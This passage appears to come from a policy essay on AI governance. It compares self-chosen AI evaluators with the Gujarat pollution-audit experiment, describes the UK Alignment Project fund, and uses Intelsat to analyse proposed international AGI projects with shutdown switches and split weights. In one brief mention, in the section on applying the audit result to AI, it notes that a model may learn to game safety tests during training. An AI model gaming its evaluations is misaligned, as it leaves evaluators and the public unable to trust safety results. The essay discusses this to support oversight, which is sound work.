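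These findings show that the evaluator isn't simply trying to please. But they don't yet test the terms Anthropic announced in October, because the company could redact any non-public information from the November review. If Anthropic still redacts most of the key evidence under the new terms' narrower categories, the terms will have changed little for the public.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

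Good evidence about auditors' incentives comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the environmental regulator required certain factories to have their pollution audited every year. Each factory chose and paid an auditor licensed by the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested another arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

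They placed about half of the factories in a treatment group by lot and left the rest under the old system. In the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory could not threaten to withhold it.
3. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards.
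4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful about the treatment factories, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones does not fully explain the difference.

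The treatment factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The largest cuts came from the factories that had polluted the most, which faced the greatest risk from an accurate report to the regulator.

A simple example shows why honesty was expensive for auditors before the experiment. Suppose a client brings an auditor a profit of 6 a year and would leave after an unfavourable report. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, keeping the client is worth 60. If a false report has a one-in-five chance of discovery, and discovery would cost the auditor 60, lying costs 12 on average and telling the truth costs 60. Once a pool assigns the work, telling the truth costs nothing, so even a modest chance of discovery is enough to deter lying. But the experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much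 of the improvement came from random assignment, the pool or the repeat checks.

### How far the result applies to AI

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, as the factories did under the old system, and decide whether to invite them back. The comparison is weaker on payment. Donations provide most of METR's funding, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies. It does, however, make significant use of the companies' models for free. Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot.

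Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator, because the evaluator may still depend on the lab for access. One that has built its research programme around privileged access could lose as much from exclusion as a Gujarat auditor would from losing a client. METR's own account of why it offered companies a silent exit suggests that such dependence affects even a careful, unpaid evaluator. However, METR also has a reputation to protect among specialists who read its reports closely, which the Gujarat auditors probably did not have.

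Repeat checks would be harder to apply to AI. A technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and compare the reading with the legal limit, but a second AI evaluator would need the same models and records, and might reasonably choose different tests. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

Evaluators also have no legal limit to compare the result with. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI might undermine human control. A model may do well on a safety test because it learned to game the test during training. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can challenge the evaluators'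 judgment. Otherwise, the field may never develop the standards that an audit needs.

The effect on pollution also depended on a regulator that could shut a factory down. Most AI evaluators can only publish, and the audited company may remove some of what they write. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those examiners' reports are usually confidential, and the agencies that employ them can order a bank to change its behaviour. The Gujarat result is therefore a good reason to take the choice of evaluator away from the labs, but a weaker reason to expect that labs will then behave better.

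### The White House accord

The US government has asked for outside auditors but has so far left that choice to the companies. On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic says these include partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators.

On 3 December Reuters reported the first deadlines, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

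If the companies hire auditors in the ordinary way, they will choose them, pay them and be able to dismiss them. This is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, except that no law would require an audit. A company must also pick its auditor a month before the standards are due, so it can't choose one for its ability to check them. Once under contract, the auditor may have an interest in standards that suit its client.

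Anthropic and OpenAI can say their existing evaluators fulfil the pledge. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI described its pilot as a way of honouring the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. The accord could thus raise the standard for a company with no outside evaluators but lower it for one that had promised more.

### A body between labs and evaluators

The smallest reform would be to change who within each company hires the evaluators. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it for consulting and other work than for the audit. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also created a public board to inspect the auditors.

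OpenAI's safety committee could hire the company's assessors in the same way, and Anthropic's trustees could choose its evaluators. Neither body would need a new law to do this, and the evaluators would owe their positions to people charged with protecting the company's mission. But each company would still pay its evaluators and control their access.

A more ambitious proposal, made in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is for governments to set the results they want and license private regulators to find ways of achieving them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar idea under the name "independent verification organisations". A Californian bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have given developers certified by such bodies some protection against lawsuits.

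Licensing could bring in expertise that governments have trouble hiring, and competition might produce better tests. Licensing alone would not make the verifiers honest, since the auditors in Gujarat were also licensed. Legal protection would increase the risk of dishonesty, because it would make a lenient certificate worth more to the company that bought it.

Banking shows the risk of letting companies choose who supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from one federal supervisor to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Several large lenders under that office failed during the financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress voted to abolish it. Countrywide's previous supervisor also depended on fees from banks, so fee income alone does not explain the difference between the two. But a supervisor that loses income when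 a company leaves has a reason to keep the company happy, even if the company can't negotiate the fee.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a third design, in which AI companies pay into a pool and a separate board assigns the evaluators. The board would set the length of each assignment, and only the board could end it early. It would also rule on disputes over access and redactions, and send a second team to repeat some of the most important tests. Evaluators could then spend months learning a lab's systems without fearing that an unwelcome finding would waste that work.

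Our interpretation is that, by the six tests of impartiality, such a board would resemble a mediating body more than any evaluator does today. Both sides would depend on it, evaluators for access and labs for its assessments. It would fail the second test if the companies that paid into the pool could appoint its members. It would also need legal or contractual power over access, because otherwise a lab could agree to the assignment and then withhold the records.

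### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Money is probably the least serious obstacle for the largest labs. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a levy of 0.1 per cent would raise about $67 million a year, enough for 67 evaluators if each cost $1 million a year, including equipment and support. The levy should rise with revenue, because a flat fee that is trivial for Anthropic could ruin a small developer. Besides paying the levy, the labs would have to provide computing time and have their engineers spend hours answering questions.

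There are too few suitable evaluators to spend the money on. Placing six at each of the six companies that made the December commitments would take 36 people, and METR lists only 27 technical staff, so it couldn't fill the posts even if it stopped all its other work. Random assignment would also make little difference when only a handful of organisations can do the job and each specialises in something different. Until there are more evaluators, the board could do more good by setting terms of several years and keeping the labs out of renewal decisions.

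Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). This could relieve the shortage, but Anthropic would be helping to build an organisation that evaluates it. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its investment would average at least $200 million a year, which is small compared with Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, but the Accenture unit that does the evaluations could depend on it heavily. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, so the partners could still route the money through a pool.

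Labs have a stronger objection, which is secrecy. An evaluator who moves from one lab to another may remember how the first trains its models, and a shared board would be an attractive target for spies. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the labs evidently think they can manage some of this risk. Separate teams, long assignments and a ban on taking a job at a rival lab soon afterwards would reduce it further, but these measures require more people, which makes the shortage worse.

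Evaluators might also compete to please the board instead of the labs. A board that preferred familiar methods could shut out a newcomer with a better test, which is a real danger in a field as young as the one Cotra describes. The board could reserve part of the pool for unfamiliar approaches. It could also require labs to publish any evidence that would not help attackers or reveal a real trade secret, so that researchers the board did not choose could check its evaluators' conclusions.

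## The Alignment Project, a shared fund for safety research

The British government already runs a similar pool, but it funds research instead of evaluations. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), leads the Alignment Project. Governments, foundations, AI labs and cloud companies give the project money or compute, which the institute passes on to outside researchers who study alignment, or how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Applicants ask a public body with no AI products to sell for these resources, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on its own managers for compute.

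### Who gives what

The fund opened in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, among the backers. It says AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply compute.

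OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, together with Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the fund, and nearly half of the £12 million added that month. The institute doesn't seem to have published what Anthropic, Microsoft or the British government gave, or how much of the total is credits, so outsiders can't work out how far the fund depends on AI companies.

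The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If those 60 shared the whole £27 million, they would receive an average of £450,000 each. One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict.

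Few results have appeared, since most grants run for six months to two years. One is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It studies a way of shaping a model's behaviour partway through training, on which OpenAI and Anthropic have both published work. Labs have an interest in finding that their own methods work, so testing such methods is a good use of outside money, even when some of it comes from the labs.

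In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the government promised a second round for summer 2026. The institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, its overview of the fund, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason, so the change is not evidence that contributors withdrew.

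### One grant from call to award

The institute runs most of the process itself, as it set out in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

1. The institute sets the agenda. It asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Seven outside advisers guide the research focus.
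2. Applicants describe the problem in up to 500 words, with a short plan and budget. Experts called research sponsors judge whether the proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. A proposal must pass on every point.
3. Each shortlisted team spends three or four weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor from the institute.
4. A separate panel assesses the full proposal. The sponsor takes no part, because people tend to favour a project they have helped to write.
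5. A selection board decides, and the successful team's employer signs a contract with whichever funder is paying.

DSIT has published its standard contract, which it does not normally negotiate. DSIT pays the grant monthly, after the recipient has done the work and paid for it. The recipient may spend the grant only on the agreed activities and may not change them, but DSIT can alter their scope or the size of the grant with reasonable notice.

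Either side can also end the grant with 30 working days' notice, so the fund creates a small hold-up risk of its own. If a university hires a researcher for a year at £6,000 a month and DSIT gives notice after three months, the grant stops about six weeks later. Unless the university finds the researcher other work, it still has to pay the remaining salary of about seven and a half months, or £45,000, and DSIT accepts no liability for that.

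The recipient owns the results. DSIT gets a permanent, free licence to use them to support other projects, and can extend that licence to others. A lab that contributes to the fund therefore gains no ownership of work that DSIT pays for, although DSIT could share the results with it. A research grant can cover publishing costs, but the institute told applicants that it would settle any limits on publication case by case, and that investors might treat some findings as commercially sensitive.

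Applicants request compute in their proposals and can ask for dedicated hardware if security requires it. In August 2025 the institute said it had a substantial compute budget with AWS and other providers, but it had not yet announced how it would allocate the AWS credits.

### What a contributing lab can influence

No contributing lab appoints the institute's staff or can dismiss them. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. This is believable because full applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI joined.

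Anthropic and AWS had backed the project from the beginning. The institute's rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, but nothing public shows whether either company did so. A funder can also write its own contract with different terms on ownership and publication. The protections in DSIT's contract therefore apply only to the projects DSIT funds, and the institute has not published a list of which funder pays for which project.

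Private investors may buy a stake in a for-profit applicant instead of giving it a grant. They then gain if the company's product sells, but may lose if its safety researchers publish a method that anyone can copy.

A lab also gains influence when it contributes in kind. API credits let a researcher query a model but not inspect its weights, and the lab decides which models the credits cover. Researchers who rely on one company's model may therefore be as reluctant to offend that company as an outside evaluator would be, even if the institute awarded the grant.

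Some of the advisers also have ties to AI labs or grant winners. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and the UK AI Security Institute lists Sydney Levine as a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The advisers' stated job is to guide the choice of subjects, not to pick winners, and the institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. In a field this small, it would be hard to find seven experts with no connection to any lab or applicant, but the institute could still publish who stood aside from which decision.

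### The labs' own fund

AI companies have also set up a fund that no government runs. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, in 2023. That October, they and several philanthropic donors announced the AI Safety Fund, with more than $10 million for independent research. By comparison, the Alignment Project's £27 million is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant.

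The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that specialised in mediation, originally administered the AI Safety Fund, which supports research into the risks of the labs' products. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Forum, an association that answers to those same labs, took over managing the fund.

This is a step backwards on the second of the six tests, which concerns appointment, though that is an interpretation and not a finding about any particular grant. Meridian also depended on the Forum for the work, but it had other clients and its own reputation to protect. The Forum has an advantage in expertise, because its members know where their models are weak and can tell researchers which questions matter. But a researcher who hopes to show that a member's safeguards don't work would probably prefer to apply to another funder.

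### Why cheaper compute may not buy safety

Both funds try to increase safety research by making it cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, shows that subsidizing compute for companies that are racing each other can reduce safety. In their model, each company divides its spending between performance, which helps it beat its rivals, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. In their numerical results, cheaper compute makes the outcome less safe when the companies are identical and performance grows faster with spending than safety does.

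Suppose a lab splits 20 units of compute equally between performance and safety. Each doubling of performance compute makes its model 1.8 times as capable, each doubling of safety compute makes its safeguards 1.5 times as strong, and danger is proportional to capability divided by safeguard strength. A government then gives the lab another 20 units. If the lab keeps splitting its compute equally, the danger rises by 20 per cent. If it puts all 20 new units into safety, the safeguards become about 1.9 times as strong and the danger falls by almost half.

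The government might therefore earmark the 20 units for safety, but the lab can comply and still move its own 10 safety units to performance. It then has 20 units for each, as it would if the gift had no conditions. An earmark changes the outcome only if it exceeds what the lab would have spent on safety anyway, or if someone can check that the lab has not cut its own contribution.

This is a much smaller problem for a university group that has no commercial model to improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows spending on cloud computing only when it is essential to the research, and DSIT can audit a recipient for up to seven years after the agreement ends. Some of the switching could happen at the contributing labs instead. OpenAI describes its grant as additional to its own safety research, but a lab under pressure to save money could cite the fund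 as a reason to hire fewer safety researchers.

Jensen and colleagues' result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on real labs. Researchers have no agreed measure of safety, so they cannot say whether safety grows more slowly with compute than performance does. In the model, companies produce their own safety, whereas the Alignment Project pays for research that any lab may be able to use. The model is more relevant to governments that want to give cheap compute to a favoured lab. It suggests that subsidising a company much more cautious than its rivals usually improves safety, but that subsidising one only slightly more cautious often reduces it.

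### The state as the outside decision-maker

The fund's main strength is that someone outside the contributing companies chooses the projects. The institute does not sell compute or compete with the labs, and it does not need any one of them to approve its decisions. It therefore resembles the outsider in team production theory, though its backers do not present it as a mediating body. Its task is easier than that outsider's because the contributors are not claiming shares of a joint income.

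The Alignment Project cannot make its backers keep contributing. Suppose a piece of safety research costs 10 and would be worth 3 to each of five labs. It is worth 15 to them together, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay, since anyone can read the published results. Google, for example, is not among the project's listed backers but can use its findings. A voluntary fund relieves this problem only while enough contributors stay. Backers could reduce the risk of departures by signing binding pledges for several years, which would also let researchers plan beyond a single grant.

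The amounts are also tiny for the industry. At the rate of revenue Mowshowitz reported for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in as much as the entire fund in about five hours. Any lab could afford such a contribution, but the institute's other partners couldn't use a threat to withdraw it to bargain over how the lab behaves.

Controlling the grants also does not give the institute control over the models. Even if a researcher finds a serious flaw in an AI system and the institute agrees that it is serious, neither can use the fund to delay a release. The labs can even stop the institute from examining their models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models.

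The British government also has aims that a neutral funder would not. It presented the Alignment Project as a way to protect national security and keep Britain's "competitive edge" in AI, and it described distrust as one of the largest barriers to adoption. A government that wants people to use more AI may welcome research that makes systems safer, but be less keen on research showing that nobody should deploy them yet. DSIT's contract lets it suspend, reduce or reclaim a grant if an employee of the recipient brings the department into disrepute. Nothing suggests that DSIT has used this clause against an unwelcome finding, but a cautious university might consider the clause before publishing one.

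Britain also wants the labs' help with biosecurity. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government would put £100 million into a new laboratory and the two companies would add up to £200 million in credits and model access. The companies' support would be worth up to more than seven times the Alignment Project, and a minister counting on it has a reason to avoid a quarrel over a £450,000 grant. The institute would be better protected if the selection board had fixed terms and published its reasons, so that neither a lab nor a minister could quietly reverse a decision.

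## Intelsat and proposals for a jointly owned AI project

The Alignment Project's backers donate their money and earn no joint income. By contrast, the members of Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, each paid for part of a shared system, earned a return on their investment and voted on how to run it. Some researchers now want governments to build AGI in a similar way, as joint owners of a single project.

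### Comsat's 61 votes

Intelsat's largest owner was the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that the US Congress created in 1962. Telecommunications carriers and the public each held half of its shares, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, recounts this history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The US government was behind in the space race and hoped to win over developing countries. It also feared that AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would, if left to itself, build a network that served only rich countries.

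The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators estimated the quotas from international telephone traffic. They also counted very long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, which raised the American share. Comsat received 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. The European members together held 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan held the remaining 8.5.

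A committee of members' representatives settled ordinary matters by a simple majority, so Comsat, with 61 of the 100 votes, could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. These included the type of satellite, the budget, the price of using the system and any large contract. Comsat could block any of these decisions, because the other members had only 39 votes together, but it could not pass one alone.

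For some decisions needed to get the first global system into orbit, the number of votes Comsat needed from other members fell from 12.5 to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so if all three sided with Comsat, a united Europe could delay these decisions but not stop them. Britain had 8.4, just too few to give Comsat its majority alone. According to Forethought, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, though members have less reason to hold a vote when they know how it would end.

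Comsat also managed the system. It drew up the budget, compared bids and signed contracts, although it needed the committee's approval for contracts above $500,000. The committee paid Comsat's costs and a fee. The fee was one of the fourteen protected matters, so Comsat could not raise it without support from other members. By the six tests of impartiality, Comsat would arguably still have made a poor mediator, because it voted on its own fee and the other members could not replace it, as the treaty named it as manager.

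### Why the others signed

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. Members received satellite service, a return on their capital and free use of inventions made under the consortium's contracts. Their companies also got a share of the manufacturing work in rough proportion to the quotas, but only when their bids matched the competition on quality, price and delivery.

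The Americans needed the other countries too, because a global system required ground stations abroad and radio frequencies from an international body in which each country had one vote. A system imposed by one country would also have been worth less as propaganda.

Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the other members accepted unequal terms in return for a promise to renegotiate. The treaty required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the new agreement had to give all parties a chance to influence general policy.

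The promise had a weakness, because the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them. The permanent agreement also needed approval from states with at least two-thirds of the quotas, so the United States could have blocked it. The members had hoped to bring it into force by January 1970, but negotiations lasted until 1971, and it took effect in February 1973.

The United States probably accepted a smaller role partly because it had already won the decisions it cared about most. Intelsat had chosen satellites that stay above one point on the Earth. These satellites need simpler ground stations, which suited developing countries. By 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought describes the United States as trading long-term influence for speed and early control.

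### Votes tied to use

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) contains the permanent terms, under which Intelsat became a legal person that owned the satellites itself, much like the corporation in Blair and Stout's theory. Under the interim treaty, the members had owned the satellites jointly.

Each member's investment share now followed its share of the system's use, apart from a small minimum share. This largely removed a conflict over prices. If Intelsat raises its total charges by 100 and passes the money to its owners, a member with 10 per cent of both use and ownership pays 10 more and receives 10 more. A member with 10 per cent of use but only 2 per cent of ownership would lose 8, so it would always want lower prices.

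Each governor on the new board had votes in proportion to the part of their investment share that came from international and similar services. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, and the other governors divided any excess equally. Substantive decisions needed approval from either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, however few votes they held.

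Suppose the members are voting on a large satellite contract, Comsat's share is 61 per cent under both agreements, and the board has twenty governors.

| | 1964 rules | 1973 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Comsat's votes | 61 | 40 |
| Everyone else's votes | 39 | 60 |
| Support Comsat needs to win | 12.5 votes, or 8.5 after 60 days if the contract is for the first global system | 26.7 votes from at least three governors, or any 16 governors |
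| Support Comsat needs to block | None | Three governors |

Under the 1973 rules, the others still cannot outvote Comsat by weight, because their 60 votes fall short of two-thirds. But seventeen governors can approve the contract whatever their voting weight, so to block it Comsat has to persuade three other governors to vote against it.

Management changed more slowly. Comsat kept running the technical side for six years under a contract that covered its costs and paid a fixed fee. A director general then took over. The board appointed the director general, but an assembly of all the member states had to confirm the appointment. Each state had one vote in that assembly, even if it hardly used the satellites.

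For legal disputes, each side chose one member of a three-person tribunal. Those two chose its president from a panel of eleven legal experts selected by the assembly. If they could not agree, the panel's chairman chose the president. Of Intelsat's bodies, the tribunal probably came closest to passing the tests on stake and appointment. It dealt only with legal rights, so the governors still had to bargain over what to build and what to charge.

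### How the consortium ended

Intelsat had no competitor for most international satellite traffic in its first decade. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small. Intelsat's own members were a bigger threat, because the permanent agreement let them join a separate international system after consulting the assembly, which could only make recommendations. Regional systems such as Europe's Eutelsat grew in the 1980s, and optical-fibre cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s.

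Tying ownership to use made it easy for members to leave Intelsat gradually. A member could keep its seat in the assembly while sending most of its calls through a competitor. Moving traffic elsewhere also reduced its investment share, and the remaining members had to make up the difference.

Competition also undermined Intelsat's support for poorer countries, because Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of service. Suppose a circuit costs Intelsat $4 on a busy Atlantic route and $9 on a quiet African one, and it charges $10 on both. If a cable company offers the Atlantic route for $6 and Intelsat matches that price, it must also charge $6 on the African route, and it loses $3 on each circuit there. Rich countries had little reason to keep paying for this support, especially after the Cold War ended and the United States no longer needed satellites to win over developing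 countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's 2025 report presents Intelsat as evidence that governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance, but does not argue that they should build AGI this way. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which Forethought published as work in progress in January 2026, proposes a concrete design. Its author tentatively favours an international project but expects many details to be wrong.

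The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Members would also agree not to carry out very large training runs outside the project without its approval.

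The project would own the models. If the technology allows, each of the nine founders would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down.

Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries that follow the rules without joining would share 10 per cent, and later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy equity but not vote.

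The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which lab to hire, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But the draft treaty attached to the proposal requires only two-thirds of the votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the project counted only the other 77 per cent, the American share of 52 per cent would carry 67.5 per cent of the votes. The United States could then make every major decision alone, so the treaty also needs to require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

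The proposal has no separate body for safety research. The hired labs would presumably do most of it, under a safety policy approved by two-thirds of members' votes. Members would also set limits on the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country. But a lab under contract has the same incentive to put products first that OpenAI had with its Superalignment team. The United States could also set the safety budget by simple majority.

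The draft treaty also lacks a tribunal like Intelsat's. Members would vote on how to enforce the agreement, and because this counts as a major decision, the United States could block enforcement against itself. Adding Intelsat's arbitration rules would be easy, but a ruling would achieve little if the losing country controlled the data centres.

### A CERN for AI

A rival design is named after CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, whose members jointly pay for particle accelerators that few of them could build alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, however much it pays.

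The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada as members. They would keep ultimate control of the institution, presumably including its weights and compute. Different levels of membership would protect sensitive technology as more countries joined.

*CERN for AI*, an earlier report by the International Center for Future Generations, proposed an institution with trustworthy AI as its core mission, making safety a larger part of its purpose than in Forethought's design. The report also recommended several competing lines of research. Two independent expert boards would guide the work, one on whether it still served the mission and the other on scaling and deployment. The boards would be advisers rather than mediators, because governments would have the final say.

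The centre favours setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of European Union body that can bring together governments, companies and research organisations. The EU regulation that created it would have to set the voting rules. Such regulations normally give the EU's Court of Justice a role in disputes, so the project would have an established court that no single member controls. Choosing the voting rules would still be difficult. If each country had one vote, as at CERN, Germany might hesitate to pay many times as much as Malta for the same influence. Votes weighted by financial contribution could let a few large contributors dominate.

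In December 2026, seven European countries launched a nonprofit AI laboratory called EFAI. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes it as a public-private venture in "sovereign AI research". Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it would combine public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

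EFAI is closer to a CERN for AI than to Intelsat, but much smaller. Its private commitments average €160 million a year, while the earlier CERN for AI report called for at least €10 billion a year for compute alone. EFAI also faces a problem common to all these projects, because companies that fund the nonprofit's research may want early access to its models or a say in what it studies. The member countries will have to decide how much of either to allow.

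### Counting contributions

Intelsat's members contributed money, bought the technology from contractors and could measure how much capacity each of them used, so they never had to work out whose effort had made the satellites valuable. An AGI project could also count each country's queries, but the count would be a poor measure of what the country had contributed. For example, a safety team may contribute by persuading the project to delay a dangerous model that the team hardly uses.

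Forethought's draft also lets members contribute goods and services instead of money. Someone would then have to compare the value of Dutch chipmaking machines with that of American training expertise, and the members would again argue over contributions they can't separate. The proposal avoids part of this argument by fixing the American share at 52 per cent, which the author thinks is politically realistic.

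Fixed ownership shares bring back the conflict over prices that Intelsat had largely removed. If the United States owned 52 per cent of the project but accounted for 30 per cent of its use, it would pay 30 of every extra 100 in charges and receive 52, leaving it 22 better off. Prices are not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States could raise them alone.

The list of founders is also political. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the proposed founders because its absence might make China more willing to join. Under property-rights theory, however, ownership should go to the party whose investment is most critical, and Forethought itself calls Taiwan's chip manufacturer TSMC irreplaceable for now.

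### What a departing member could take

A country that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it. It had to pay its share of contracts already signed, and under the interim treaty it could use the consortium's inventions royalty-free only for the joint system. The treaty excluded rocket technology from this sharing. Model weights are easier to take than a satellite, and researchers who leave a joint AI project remember how they trained the model.

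Splitting the encrypted weights would protect stored copies. But a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so a government that seized a working data centre might get the weights without anyone else's part. The proposal therefore adds the shutdown switches. A founder able to use them alone could threaten to stop a costly training run unless it got better terms, but if several founders had to act together, they might be too late.

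Forethought proposes to protect secrecy mainly by keeping the group small. Founders would have full access to the technology, and later members would have less. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose access to AI-related trade, which would make stolen knowledge less useful. This could deter a small country, but the United States could veto any penalty against itself.

Sharing would also be hard to negotiate. The American government, which restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, would have to trust eight other governments with much more than that. Forethought expects allies to have more bargaining power than they had in 1964, because American labs depend on foreign chip suppliers. That might get the allies better terms, though Forethought concedes it could also slow the talks.

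Private companies are another obstacle. The American government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled the launchers, whereas companies own most AI chips and lead AI research. The first Intelsat system was estimated to cost $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone has signed compute contracts worth more than 300 times that. Forethought argues that governments may become more involved as AI's costs, risks and military importance grow, and that the gains could be large enough for even a small share to satisfy most members. Larger gains would also give members more reason to take the technology and leave.

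### When to renegotiate

Forethought's draft follows Intelsat in leaving permanent terms to be settled later. Members would agree on them within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had been developed. Microsoft and OpenAI gave up a similar arrangement before any panel had ruled. This committee's decision would matter far more, because it would start the five-year period for agreeing on a new division of power.

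The timing also makes the promise much less valuable than it was in 1964. European countries could accept a weak position then because they expected to catch up. A country that controls AGI might instead move further ahead each year, as Forethought acknowledges, and so need its partners less when the talks begin. The other members would have more bargaining power if the treaty scheduled the talks for a date before anyone expected AGI, while the project still depended on their chips, money and researchers.
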